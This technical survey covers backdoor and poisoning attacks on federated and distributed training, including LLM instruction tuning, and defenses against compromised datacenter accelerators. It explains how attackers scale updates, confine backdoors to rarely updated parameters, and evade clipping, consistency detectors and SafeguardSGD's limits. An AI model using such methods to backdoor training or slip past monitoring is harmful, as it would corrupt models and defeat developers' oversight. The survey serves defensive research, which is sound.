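A malicious client can train on examples that teach a backdoor, but averaging cancels most of its contribution, and further training quickly erases the rest. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues got around this with model replacement in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). The attacker trains a backdoored copy of the shared model and scales up the update to offset the averaging. If the server gives each update a weight of one hundredth, an update 100 times as large replaces the shared model with the attacker's copy. This works best late in training, when the honest updates mostly cancel out.

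"How to Backdoor Federated Learning" tests a backdoor attack on two tasks. In the first, 100 clients trained an image classifier, and the attacker wanted it to label cars with certain features, such as a racing stripe, as birds. In the second, about 83,000 Reddit users served as clients for a word-prediction model with 10 million parameters, and the attacker wanted it to complete phrases such as "pasta from Astoria is" with a chosen word. In both tasks, one malicious update in one round raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on ordinary inputs.

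An attacker who controls several clients has more chances to take part in training. In the word-prediction task, controlling eight of 80,000 clients was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. Attackers who could only poison their clients' data needed far more clients. The paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5% of clients, or 2,000, in another.

Krum made the attack easier because it doesn't average the clients' models, so the attacker only had to submit a backdoored model close to the current one. A median would have resisted model replacement, but it lowered word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack, because the clients' data differed so much.

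A single enormous update is unlike a small, sustained bias, and a datacenter could easily notice it. A compromised accelerator might act more like a client in the weaker attack, which submits ordinary-sized updates computed from poisoned data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this weaker attack worked very slowly, even when the server often selected the attacker. But an accelerator in a datacenter takes part in every training step, so slowness would matter less to an attacker there.

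### Clipping each client's update

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) replied in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* that norm clipping, a simple defense, weakens model replacement. The server limits the length of each client's update before averaging, much as gradient clipping limits the length of a gradient.

"Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?" reports experiments on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by certain people as 1s. Honest clients could hold correctly labeled examples of those 7s, a possibility that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had mostly ruled out. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. With one attacker in every round, capping each update's norm at 3 stopped the backdoor from taking hold and barely affected ordinary accuracy. A cap of 5 was too loose, but adding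 a small amount of random noise to every parameter helped weaken the backdoor. Even without a defense, the attack became less effective when the attacker controlled under 1% of clients.

Norm clipping works less well on some other tasks. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the test with word prediction on Reddit comments, where clipping left the accuracy of three backdoors at 60% to 70%.

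Clipping also limits only how far an attacker can move the model in one round. With 30 equally weighted clients and a clipping limit of 3, one attacker can move the average by at most 0.1 per round. If the attacker pushes in the same direction for 50 rounds, the total shift can reach 5 unless honest updates counteract it.

Datacenter runs normally clip the gradient after averaging, which protects less against a single bad worker than clipping each worker's gradient first. If one worker sends a gradient large enough to dominate the average, clipping the average restores a normal length but keeps the attacker's direction, though the developer would see that clipping had become unusually frequent. Limiting each worker's influence requires clipping before the all-reduce, but a compromised accelerator can't be trusted to clip its own gradient.

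### Backdoors in rare inputs

Honest clients can correct a backdoor only if their data include similar examples. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) therefore targeted inputs that rarely appear in the training data. One backdoor made an image classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10, the classifier's standard training set, contains no pictures of that airline's planes. Another backdoor made a model rate positive tweets about one Greek film director as negative.

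These backdoors worked across five tasks, with 200 to 80,000 clients, when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious. Wang and colleagues then tested five defenses on three of the tasks, with an attacker taking part once every ten rounds: norm clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum (a version of Krum that averages several updates), a geometric median, and clipping with added noise. Attackers who controlled their own training procedure, and kept the length of each update within a carefully chosen limit, got past all five. Attackers who could only change their data usually failed against Krum but succeeded against norm clipping and the geometric median. Wang and colleagues suggest that the backdoor can enter gradually over a series of rounds. When the attacker took part less often, the backdoor took longer to appear but still appeared if training continued long enough.

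The defenses also harmed honest clients with unusual data. In one test, Krum never selected updates from ten honest clients that held correctly labeled pictures of Southwest planes.

Wang and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a network differs anywhere from the correct function is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Practical tests may still find particular backdoors, but the result gives developers a reason to check the training computation as well as the finished model.

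Every backdoor in these experiments came from a client that trained on examples chosen by the attacker. A compromised chip or kernel has no ready source of such examples, so the results provide little evidence about what an attacker could do by tampering with arithmetic alone.

### How many clients an attacker could control

Much of the earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled a large minority of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argued that this is unrealistic for large consumer systems. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. They considered 0.1% of clients a plausible upper limit for attackers who only change training data, and 0.01% for those who take over devices and manipulate updates directly.

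They studied attacks that try to make a model less accurate in general, not backdoors. Even with plain averaging, most models remained usable. The introduction to their paper gives these accuracies:

| Task | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Manipulated updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
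| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The results section reports the accuracy losses on FEMNIST differently, as about 5 percentage points for poisoned data and only 2 for manipulated updates. Both sets of figures use the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that an attacker ruined late in training could still score well.

With robust aggregation rules, accuracy losses were mostly under 1 percentage point even when 1% of clients were malicious, and norm clipping did about as well as methods that need more computation. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested slow poisoning, with 0.1% of clients malicious for 5,000 rounds. Multi-Krum and trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points with norm clipping.

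This result is less reassuring for a datacenter, because the protection comes partly from selecting clients at random. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50 per round, an attacker takes part in only about one round in 20. One compromised accelerator among 1,024 is also about 0.1% of the workers, but it takes part in every step. However, averaging over 1,024 workers dilutes its gradient more than averaging over 50 clients would.

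Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider federated learning among up to 100 organizations, such as banks, that all take part in every round, a setting closer to a datacenter. They dismiss model poisoning in this setting because the organizations have contracts and professionally maintained software, which makes a lasting break-in unlikely. They didn't test whether training would survive such a break-in, which a developer worried about compromised accelerators or kernels has to assume has already happened.

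Some researchers replied that an attacker needn't take over real phones. *MPAF* (2022) proposed adding fake clients instead, which take few resources to simulate. But Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, concede that systems such as Gboard and Siri have protections against large numbers of fake clients. They see the danger mainly in applications built on less secure platforms.

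### Pushing in one direction for many rounds

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) is the strongest reply and the closest federated work to a sustained bias. Xie, Fang and Gong noticed that earlier attacks partly canceled themselves out because a malicious client might raise a parameter in one round and lower it in the next.

The effect is clear in an earlier attack on a digit classifier that used trimmed mean. For roughly the first 1,000 rounds, only about 10% of the attack's pushes changed direction from one round to the next, and the model made many errors. Later the share rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

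The PoisonedFL attack picks a random direction at the start and keeps pushing the shared model that way. It adjusts the size of the push according to whether the model has been moving in that direction. The attacker needs no information about honest clients' data or the defense. In the main tests, 240 fake clients joined 1,200 real ones, and the server selected a tenth of the clients in each round.

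The PoisonedFL attack defeated all eight defenses that Xie, Fang and Gong tested. Against the trimmed-mean defense, it raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 2.1% to 88.7%. The best of seven earlier attacks raised it to 11.3%, and the attack of Baruch and colleagues raised it to 2.8%. Across five datasets and nine ways of combining updates, including plain averaging, PoisonedFL reduced the model to roughly random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 cases.

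Pushing a model in a random direction was enough to ruin it, which supports the view that sabotage is easier than implanting a behavior. But the attackers made up a sixth of all clients, and Xie, Fang and Gong set a minimum size for the push because very small pushes had little effect. The experiments don't show that one slightly biased worker among a thousand could ruin a model.

One of the eight defenses did compare each client's updates over time, but it looks for inconsistency from round to round, so a very consistent attacker escapes it. Xie, Fang and Gong then designed a detector that looks for suspiciously consistent signs, and found that randomly reversing a small share of the signs in each round evaded it. They didn't test a running sum of each worker's gradients. Reversing 10% of the signs at random would leave 80% of the drift, so such a sum should still reveal the attacker eventually,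 provided honest workers' sums don't drift apart as well.

The two sides of the dispute mostly describe different situations. Simple defenses held up when attackers controlled at most 1% of clients and tried to lower accuracy, but failed when attackers controlled a sixth of clients and consistently manipulated their updates. Neither result establishes whether simple defenses stop backdoors, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues had implanted using 1% of clients or fewer.

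### How long a backdoor lasts

Backdoors usually fade once the attacker stops, because updates from honest clients gradually overwrite the weights that store them. In the experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, backdoors from very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those from late in training tended to last. Backdoors with rare triggers also lasted longer. Most of the weights in their word-prediction model represent individual words, and a client changes only those for words in its own data, so few clients changed the weights for an unusual phrase.

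*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) made backdoors more durable by confining them to parameters that honest clients rarely change much. Many parameters qualify, because a small share of them accounts for most of a typical gradient's length. In the main test, a word-prediction model trained on Reddit comments, the server clipped every update and the attacker supplied about 0.2% of all updates. After the attacker stopped, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% accuracy in 11 rounds and to zero in 24. With Neurotoxin, accuracy stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170.

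A round can contain many training steps on each client, so these lifetimes don't convert directly into datacenter steps. Parameters with small gradients may also protect a malicious update less well in a large language-model run. Neurotoxin's clients use ordinary gradient descent, which hardly moves these parameters. Adam can move them as far as any others, and weight decay gradually shrinks old updates.

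An attacker who tampered with a run only briefly would do best to act near the end, when little training remains to undo the change. An attacker whose compromised accelerator or kernel stays in place until the run finishes doesn't need a durable backdoor, unless the developer continues training on clean hardware and software afterwards. That training might remove a crude backdoor, but the developer couldn't rely on it to remove one with a rare trigger.

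*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less practical than having several clients submit backdoored updates over many rounds, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may gradually vanish.

### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Research has begun to move from small classifiers to large language models, but *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defense for federated fine-tuning, describes backdoors in this setting as underexplored.

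*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies a case in which every client is honest but some unknowingly train on poisoned data. Ten clients fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B for 100 rounds, training only a small set of added weights. When 10% of all the training data contained a backdoor, the trigger worked 93% to 99.5% of the time. With 2%, it still worked more than 70% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

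With 10% of each affected client's data poisoned, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time when one client in ten was affected, but more than 60% of the time when four in ten were. Each affected client pushes the model in a similar direction, so their contributions add up.

Krum and FreqFed, a defense that examines the frequency patterns in updates, kept the trigger's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected. Krum did far better here than against Baruch and colleagues' attack, probably because nobody had designed these updates to look central. Above half, every defense tested became much less effective, and a compromised kernel would affect more than half the clients from the start.

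Zhao and colleagues also found that the backdoor's share of the update rises quickly and then declines. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples produce hardly any gradient, and affected clients look like the others again. A defender who started comparing workers late in a run could miss such a backdoor. A chip that adds a constant B would remain detectable, because its error doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

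These experiments involve a few clients and short fine-tuning runs. They do not show whether an attacker could implant a backdoor during datacenter pretraining, which uses far more data and workers.

### Which assumptions carry over to a datacenter

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues note in *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) that malicious updates are harder to detect in federated learning because the data differ from client to client. This is less of a problem in a datacenter, where the developer can shuffle the data so that all workers draw from the same source.

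The defender's main disadvantage compared with federated learning is that accelerators share software, so one compromised kernel can affect many of them. A federated attacker has to take over clients or create fake ones, and each adds only a little influence.

| Question | Federated learning on consumer devices | Datacenter run by one developer | Consequence for a datacenter's defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
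| Who holds the training data? | The clients | The developer | The developer can choose which worker processes which batch |
| Are worker identities fixed? | No, the server selects different clients each round, and some may be fake | Mostly, apart from replacements for failed machines | A long record of each worker is possible, if the developer saves data before the all-reduce |
| Are data alike across workers? | Often not | Yes, if the developer shuffles them | Honest gradients differ less, so a biased worker has less room to hide |
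| Can another machine repeat a computation? | Generally not, because the data are private | Yes, and with identical bits if training is bitwise reproducible | The developer can check a gradient directly instead of judging whether it looks normal |
| What share of workers could an attacker hold? | At most 0.1% according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, but possibly over 10% where fake clients are easy to add | About 0.1% for one accelerator in 1,024, or all of them for a compromised kernel or chip design | Methods that need an honest majority can help with a few bad accelerators, but not with a shared error |
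| Does one code base run everywhere? | Clients are meant to run the same training program, but the server usually can't verify this | Yes, usually with the same kernels on every worker | Finding a compromised kernel requires a reference that runs different code |

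## Defenses that keep a record of each worker

A developer who runs a datacenter knows which accelerator computed which gradient, and can compare the same accelerators over months. Krum, the median and trimmed mean use only the gradients from the current step, so a worker that has been slightly wrong in the same direction 100,000 times looks no more suspicious than it did at the start. A defense that keeps a record of what each worker sent can detect this repeated error.

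### The error a memoryless rule cannot remove

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a limit on all memoryless rules, including any that researchers have yet to invent. Their theorem covers every method whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the workers' names at each step. If a share δ of the workers is bad, there are training problems on which such a method ends with a loss above the minimum by at least the order of

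δσ²/μ,

however long training runs. Here σ² is the variance of one honest worker's whole gradient, which is d · s² if all d parameters have the same noise s. The loss has a curvature of at least μ in every direction, so a small μ allows flat directions and a large error.

The formula resembles the excess loss from a constant bias. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, explain that bad workers can hide a bias of about σ√δ in the noise at every step. A constant bias b raises a quadratic loss by b²/2μ, so a bias of σ√δ raises it by δσ²/2μ.

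The proof rests on two situations that produce the same list of gradients. Suppose 1,000 workers train a single weight w, and at every step about 960 of them send the gradient w and about 40 send w − 5. In the first situation, all the workers are honest, and the low values come from unusual data that each worker has a 4% chance of drawing at each step. The true gradient is then the average, w − 0.2, and the best weight is 0.2. In the second, compromised workers send the low values to imitate this pattern, so the true gradient is w and the best weight is 0. A plain average is wrong under attack, and a median is wrong if all the workers are honest. Any rule that uses only the list of gradients gives the same answer in both situations, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

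A record of which worker sent each value would show whether there is an attack. If all workers are honest, each sends a low value about once in 25 steps, but under attack the low values always come from the same group.

The proof requires at least 4(1 + log t) bad workers in a run of t steps, so that the attackers can match the random number of low values every time. For 100,000 steps, this is about 50 workers, so the theorem doesn't cover a single compromised accelerator. A record also helps only if the same workers stay bad throughout the run. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different group could turn bad at each step, the same limit would apply to every method, with or without a memory.

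### Worker momentum and centered clipping

Their own defense has each worker i keep a momentum mᵢ, with decay rate β, and send that instead of its gradient. As in the optimizer, the averaging reduces the noise but not a sustained bias. For a bias of a tenth of the gradient noise, the effect is as follows:

| Decay rate β | Steps averaged, roughly | Noise that remains | Bias of 0.1s compared with that noise |
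|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | s | 0.1 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23s | 0.4 times |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07s | 1.4 times |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.02s | 4.5 times |

The server then combines the momentums by centered clipping. It starts from v, the combined result of the previous step, and computes

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖),

where the sum runs over the n workers, ‖ ‖ stands for length, and τ is a radius that the developer chooses. A worker within τ of v counts in full. If a worker is farther away, the server shortens its difference from v to τ, so no worker can move the result by more than τ/n.

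Distant gradients may be honest, which is one reason to clip them instead of discarding them. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 16 workers with no attackers. Half the images were in one class, a quarter in the next and so on, and each worker used one image per step. With rules based on a median, the classifier learned only the two most common classes and reached at most 75% accuracy, because the other classes' gradients always looked like outliers. Centered clipping and trimmed mean did not have this problem. The researchers warn that language data also tend to produce gradients with many extreme values, so a median could be a poor choice for a language model even if every chip works correctly.

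Clipping has little effect on a small bias without momentum. Suppose one worker adds 0.1s to every parameter, v is close to the true gradient, and τ equals the typical distance of an honest worker from v. Without momentum, the biased worker is only 0.5% farther from v than the others, and clipping hardly changes its contribution. With β at 0.99, it is 73% farther away, and clipping removes about 42% of the bias. The rest still enters the weights at every step, and the method doesn't identify the worker responsible.

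The mathematical guarantee is attractive in form. Ignoring constants, the average squared length of the true gradient falls in proportion to

σ · √((1/n + δ)/T),

so the error shrinks toward zero as the number of steps T grows. With one bad worker out of n, this is only √2 times the value without any. The constants are large, however. The proof for centered clipping allows a squared error of 4,000 · δ times the squared distance between two honest workers. For one bad worker in 1,024, the permitted error is about twice as long as the distance between two honest workers, which would be no protection in practice. Karimireddy and colleagues say that they did not try to make the constants small.

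The experiments are more encouraging. They used 25 workers to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10. According to the main text, five workers were bad in most tests and 11 in the test of inner-product manipulation, but the appendix gives 11 for every test. Without momentum, the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues considerably reduced accuracy under all the robust rules, including centered clipping. Momentum generally improved every rule. Centered clipping with momentum did best in almost every test, and under the small-shift attack its accuracy was very close to that of training without attackers.

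### An attack that gets past centered clipping

In 2022, Özfatura and colleagues argued that these results gave a false sense of security. Centered clipping measures each worker's distance from the previous step's result, which every worker knows. Earlier attackers had placed their updates near the current honest average, so clipping often shortened them. An attacker who stays near the previous result avoids being clipped. Clipping also ignores direction, so it leaves a harmful vector unchanged if it falls within the radius.

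They repeated the test with 25 workers, five of them bad, and obtained these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Rule | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | Trimmed mean | 49.6% | 71.8% | 82.9% |
| Small shift | Centered clipping | 36.9% | 80.1% | 84.6% |
| New attack | Trimmed mean | 60.7% | 61.9% | 65.9% |
| New attack | Centered clipping | 22.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

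The results for the small shift confirm that momentum helps a lot. The new attack removed most of that benefit, and under it centered clipping did worse than trimmed mean at every setting. The attackers in the main tests knew the honest workers' gradients, but the attack was also quite effective when they used only the previous combined result. Every worker in an all-reduce receives that result, so a developer can't rely on keeping it from a compromised machine.

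With one bad worker out of 25, centered clipping reached 60.4% without momentum and 85.4% with momentum at β = 0.9, the latter about two points less than under the small-shift attack. With three bad workers, it fell to 71.6% at the same β. A single accelerator out of 1,024 is a much smaller share than one in 25, so it could probably do little damage of this kind when workers use momentum.

Özfatura and colleagues also tested how much these attacks depend on pushing in a consistent direction. The small shift normally points in almost the same direction from one step to the next. When they reversed its sign at every other step, the individual deviations were as large as before but no longer added up, and a model trained with trimmed mean converged normally.

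Their proposed repair makes the reference point harder to predict. The server forms small groups of workers, partly at random, and applies centered clipping to one group after another, using each result as the reference for the next. With β at 0.9, accuracy stayed near its normal level under all the attacks they tried. They acknowledge that the method weakens when several groups contain bad workers.

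### SafeguardSGD and its running sums

Worker momentum is stored on the worker itself, and a compromised worker can send any value it computes or makes up. In SafeguardSGD, the method of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, the server keeps the record instead. It sums each worker's gradients over a short window and a long one, resetting each sum when its window ends. At every step, it looks for a worker whose sum is close to those of more than half the others and uses that sum in place of the median. It removes any worker whose sum is too far from this substitute in either window, then averages the remaining workers' gradients.

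The permitted distance grows with the square root of the window's length, as the distance between honest workers' sums does, so a sustained bias eventually exceeds it. In theory, if fewer than √n of the n workers are bad (fewer than 32 of 1,024, for example), training needs no more steps than it would without them, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

The main experiment trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them bad. The short window was one pass through the data, about 500 steps, and the long one was six passes. Training on the honest workers alone gave 91.7% accuracy. Zeno, one of the memoryless rules in the comparison, scores each gradient by how much it would reduce the loss on a small sample of data.

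| What the bad workers send | SafeguardSGD | Median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average, shifted by 0.3 standard deviations | 91.8% | 21.4% | 21.5% | 33.4% |
| Their gradient, reversed | 92.1% | 22.0% | 57.0% | 22.4% |
| Their gradient, reversed and multiplied by 0.7 | 92.1% | 21.6% | 15.2% | 33.4% |
| Their gradient, reversed and multiplied by 0.6 | 89.3% | 21.4% | 12.5% | 74.5% |

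Krum isn't designed to tolerate four bad workers out of ten, but even with three it reached only 22.4% under the small shift. Against fully reversed gradients, plain averaging with no defense scored 81.4%, higher than every memoryless rule in the table.

SafeguardSGD found all four workers behind the small shift within 150 steps. At step 100, the sums of any two honest workers were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while those of an honest and a bad worker were at least 12.5 apart. The simple model of drift and noise predicts about the same ratio between these distances. After 100 steps, a shift of 0.3s per step adds up to 30s per parameter. Two honest sums then differ by about 14s, and an honest and a bad one by about 32s, which is 2.2 times as much.

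Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the last two attacks in the table against their own method. At a factor of 0.7, SafeguardSGD caught between none and all four of the bad workers, depending on the run. At 0.6 it caught none, so the weaker attack did more harm. Accuracy fell by only 2.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but it fell from 68.0% to 60.0% on CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes. An attacker who knows the limit can stay under it and still do some damage, at least when they control 40% of the workers.

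The length of the window determines how small a bias the server can find. In the experiments, the limit was about 1.5 times the distance that takes in just over half the workers. Under the simple noise model, a worker that adds B to every parameter exceeds such a limit within a window of W steps if

B > s · √(2.5/W).

A window of 3,000 steps can catch a bias as small as about 0.03s. Catching a bias of 0.001s would take a window of 2.5 million steps, which is longer than NVIDIA's whole run of 1.66 million. But a bias that small in one worker hardly matters, because even a bias of 0.03s in one worker out of 1,024 moves the average gradient by only about 0.1% of its noise.

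A single sum over the whole run would find the smallest biases but could miss a large deviation confined to a short period. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind, designed for simpler training problems. They had bad workers behave honestly for most of the run and concentrate their permitted deviation in five passes through the data. The total stayed within the normal range, so the method didn't catch them. When the attack came in the first half of the run, the weights went to infinity within one pass.

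Karimireddy and colleagues object that SafeguardSGD applies a worker's gradient before judging it, so a single enormous gradient gets through once. In their test, with four bad workers out of ten, this ruined training beyond recovery. Allen-Zhu and colleagues consider such gradients trivial to catch and note that a developer could add a separate check for them. Karimireddy and colleagues also object that the limits needed tuning for each attack, but the later version of SafeguardSGD sets them automatically. They also think it is risky to remove a suspected worker permanently. In a datacenter, a developer could leave the training rule alone and use the sums only to decide which machines to take out and test, so a false alarm would do little harm.

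### Workers that turn bad for a while

A long memory is a disadvantage when workers switch between good and bad behavior. Dorfman and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 17 workers and picked a new set of eight bad ones at regular intervals. The bad workers reversed their gradients, and the server used trimmed mean. With the momentum parameter β at 0.99, training failed when the set changed every 100 steps, but with β at 0.9 it still went well when the set changed every 20. The failures occur when the set changes about as quickly as old gradients fade from the momentum, because a worker that has just turned honest still sends momentum containing its earlier bad gradients. They also describe an attack that uses this effect to bias every worker's momentum while changing the set of bad workers only about √T times in T steps.

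Their alternative carries nothing over from one step to the next. It imitates a very large batch, which would leave a bias almost no room to hide. Using such batches directly would be hopeless, because each worker would need about T gradients at each of T steps. Instead, the server draws a random number J, which is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. Each worker computes 2ᴶ gradients at the same weights. The server combines the workers' results robustly three times, using one gradient per worker (R₀), half of the gradients (R₍J−1₎) and all of them (R₍J₎), and updates the weights with

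R₀ + 2ᴶ · (R₍J₎ − R₍J−1₎).

A batch of size 2ᴶ has probability 1/2ᴶ, which cancels the factor 2ᴶ. On average, the differences therefore add up to the result of a batch of about T gradients, while each worker computes only about log T gradients on average. Accuracy in the digit test stayed stable no matter how often the bad workers changed. On CIFAR-10, momentum with β at 0.9 did slightly better when few workers were bad at a time, and clearly worse when they were often a majority.

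The assumption of fixed identities suits a compromised chip, which can't move to another machine. But an intruder who altered a kernel on a few machines at a time could change which ones, making each machine's record less informative. Faults that come and go would have the same effect. Datacenters also replace failed machines during a run, so a developer would need to tie each record to the physical chip rather than its position in the job. Otherwise, the failed machine's record would be applied to its replacement.

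### What the records would cost

Shuffled data suit these methods too, but the records would be very large. The classifier in the SafeguardSGD experiments had about 270,000 parameters, so keeping two sums for each of ten workers took about 22 megabytes. For a trillion-parameter model with 1,000 workers, one sum per worker would take 4 petabytes at 4 bytes per number, and SafeguardSGD's two sums would take 8 petabytes.

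With worker momentum, each worker stores its own momentum. This conflicts with the usual way of saving memory, which is to divide a single shared momentum among the workers, because a momentum that belongs to one worker can't be divided this way. For the 7.5-billion-parameter model in *ZeRO*, dividing the optimizer state left 31.4 GB on each device, and a separate momentum would add about 30 GB.

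The server also needs to see the individual gradients, which all-reduce hides. Sending them all to one place would move another 4 petabytes at every step. Gorbunov and colleagues avoid this with butterfly all-reduce, in which each worker is responsible for one piece of the gradient. The worker collects that piece from every other worker, combines the copies by centered clipping, and sends out the result. Each worker transfers about as much data as in an efficient ordinary all-reduce, plus some extra numbers for checking. The amount of extra data grows with the square of the number of workers but not with the size of the model. For 1,024 workers, it is on the order of a million numbers, or about 0.01% of the gradient of a 12-billion-parameter model.

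The extra numbers are necessary because the worker that combines a piece may be compromised. When centered clipping has fully converged, the clipped differences between the workers' gradients and the result add up to zero. Each worker publishes a single number, the dot product of its clipped difference and a shared random vector. The workers draw the vector only after committing to their results, so a compromised worker can't prepare for it. If the published numbers don't add up to zero, something is wrong with that piece. This check verifies the averaging at one step and keeps no lasting record of any worker.

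Without attackers, the method had little effect on model quality. When Gorbunov and colleagues trained the language model ALBERT-large, the loss was at most 1.3% higher than with ordinary all-reduce. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.6% lower with strict clipping and 0.1% higher with loose clipping.

In a butterfly all-reduce, each piece of a worker's gradient passes through another machine in raw form, so the workers could keep compressed records of one another. Sketching, a standard compression technique, randomly assigns each parameter to one of, say, 1,000 buckets and gives it a random sign. A worker's record is then the 1,000 bucket totals. Sketches can be added over time like gradients, and the distance between two workers' sketches is typically within a few percent of the distance between their full gradient sums. For 1,000 workers, the records would shrink from 4 petabytes to 4 megabytes.

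An error of a few percent would not have hidden the twofold gap that Allen-Zhu and colleagues measured after 100 steps. But their tests used full sums, so the results don't show how well compressed sums would work. The tests of worker momentum and SafeguardSGD described here used small image classifiers. Gorbunov and colleagues applied centered clipping to a language model, but without keeping a running record of each worker's gradients.

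### Biases that a record does not reveal

Both methods measure the overall length of a worker's deviation, so they are weak against a bias in a small part of the model. With B = 0.1s, a bias in 1% of the parameters takes 10,000 steps to become as long as the summed noise, compared with 100 steps for a bias in all of them. Sketches don't help, because they preserve only the overall distance. Keeping a separate record for each layer would help if the bias is concentrated in a few layers.

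These records also miss shared errors and errors in the optimizer step, which comes after the averaging. A compromised kernel that runs on every worker has added the same T · B to every sum after T steps, so the error cancels when the server subtracts one sum from another. The kernel also shifts every worker's momentum and the reference point for clipping by the same B.

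## Recomputing gradients to check them

Gradient noise can hide a small bias from a running record for thousands of steps. A developer who owns both the data and the machines can remove the noise by giving the same batch to two workers and comparing their gradients. Both gradients contain the same noise, so they should match in every bit if training is bitwise reproducible. An exact comparison finds a bias of 0.001s in one worker in a single step, while a running sum would need about a million steps.

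### Computing every gradient several times

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses repetition to recover the exact gradient even when r workers send arbitrary values. Workers form groups of 2r + 1, and every member of a group computes the gradient of the same data. The server takes each group's majority result, then adds the results together. Even if all r bad workers are in one group, the r + 1 honest members outvote them, so the finished model is identical to one trained without bad workers. The paper also proves that fewer copies can't give this guarantee. With 2r copies, r bad workers could all send the same false gradient and tie with the r honest ones.

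This works against a bias of any size, but protecting against one bad worker triples the gradient computation, and protecting against 16 multiplies it by 33. DRACO trained much faster than methods that use a geometric median, but only because the median takes so long to compute. Compared with a plain all-reduce, the repetition only adds computation.

Detecting an error takes fewer copies of a gradient than correcting it. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (2019) starts with r + 1 copies, at least one of which must come from an honest worker. If the copies disagree, r more workers compute the same gradient, and a majority vote identifies the bad workers, which the server then removes. In *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding*, Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues (2023) use only r + 1 copies, because the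 main node resolves disagreements by computing disputed gradients itself. It never needs to compute more than r of them, since each can expose at least one bad worker. With one bad worker, both methods need two copies instead of three, which still doubles the computation.

*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) uses fewer copies of each gradient computation, at a small risk of failure. It assigns workers at random to small groups, takes a majority vote in each, and combines the results with a robust rule. One bad worker in a group of three has no effect, but two can pass on a false gradient, and the robust rule then limits the damage.

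They tested groups of three with 45 workers, five of which carried out the attack of Baruch and colleagues. A random assignment leaves about 3% of the groups with a bad majority on average, although 11% of the workers are bad. The accuracies were:

| Robust rule | CIFAR-10, rule alone | CIFAR-10, with DETOX | CIFAR-100, rule alone | CIFAR-100, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 43.7% | 86.2% | 8.6% | 59.5% |
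| Multi-Krum | 45.2% | 80.3% | 17.2% | 43.0% |
| Bulyan | 42.6% | 76.8% | 11.1% | 46.8% |

Some of the improvement may come from larger batches. With DETOX, each group's gradient was an average over 96 images, while each worker's gradient without it was an average over 32. Averaging over more images reduces the noise in a gradient, which makes a small shift harder to conceal.

The odds are better in a datacenter. If five of 1,023 workers are bad, the chance that any two share a group of three is about 2%. DRACO would need 11 copies to guarantee protection against the same five. But the developer has to keep the grouping secret, because an attacker who knew it could compromise two machines in one group. DETOX also keeps the same groups throughout training, so an unlucky grouping would do harm until the run ended.

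Rajput and colleagues note that their method requires the server to own the data, which rules out federated learning but suits a datacenter. Cost is still a serious obstacle, because few developers would pay for three times as much computing in a large run.

### Checking a few workers at a time

Repeating only a small part of the work takes much less compute. After finding that checksums missed most of their faults, Ma and colleagues suggested adding a shadow replica, an extra worker that repeats one other worker's computation at each step. Both workers use the same data, and the system compares their gradients during the all-reduce. Ma and colleagues did not test the idea, but they liken it to the scanners that Google ran on spare machines while training Gemini.

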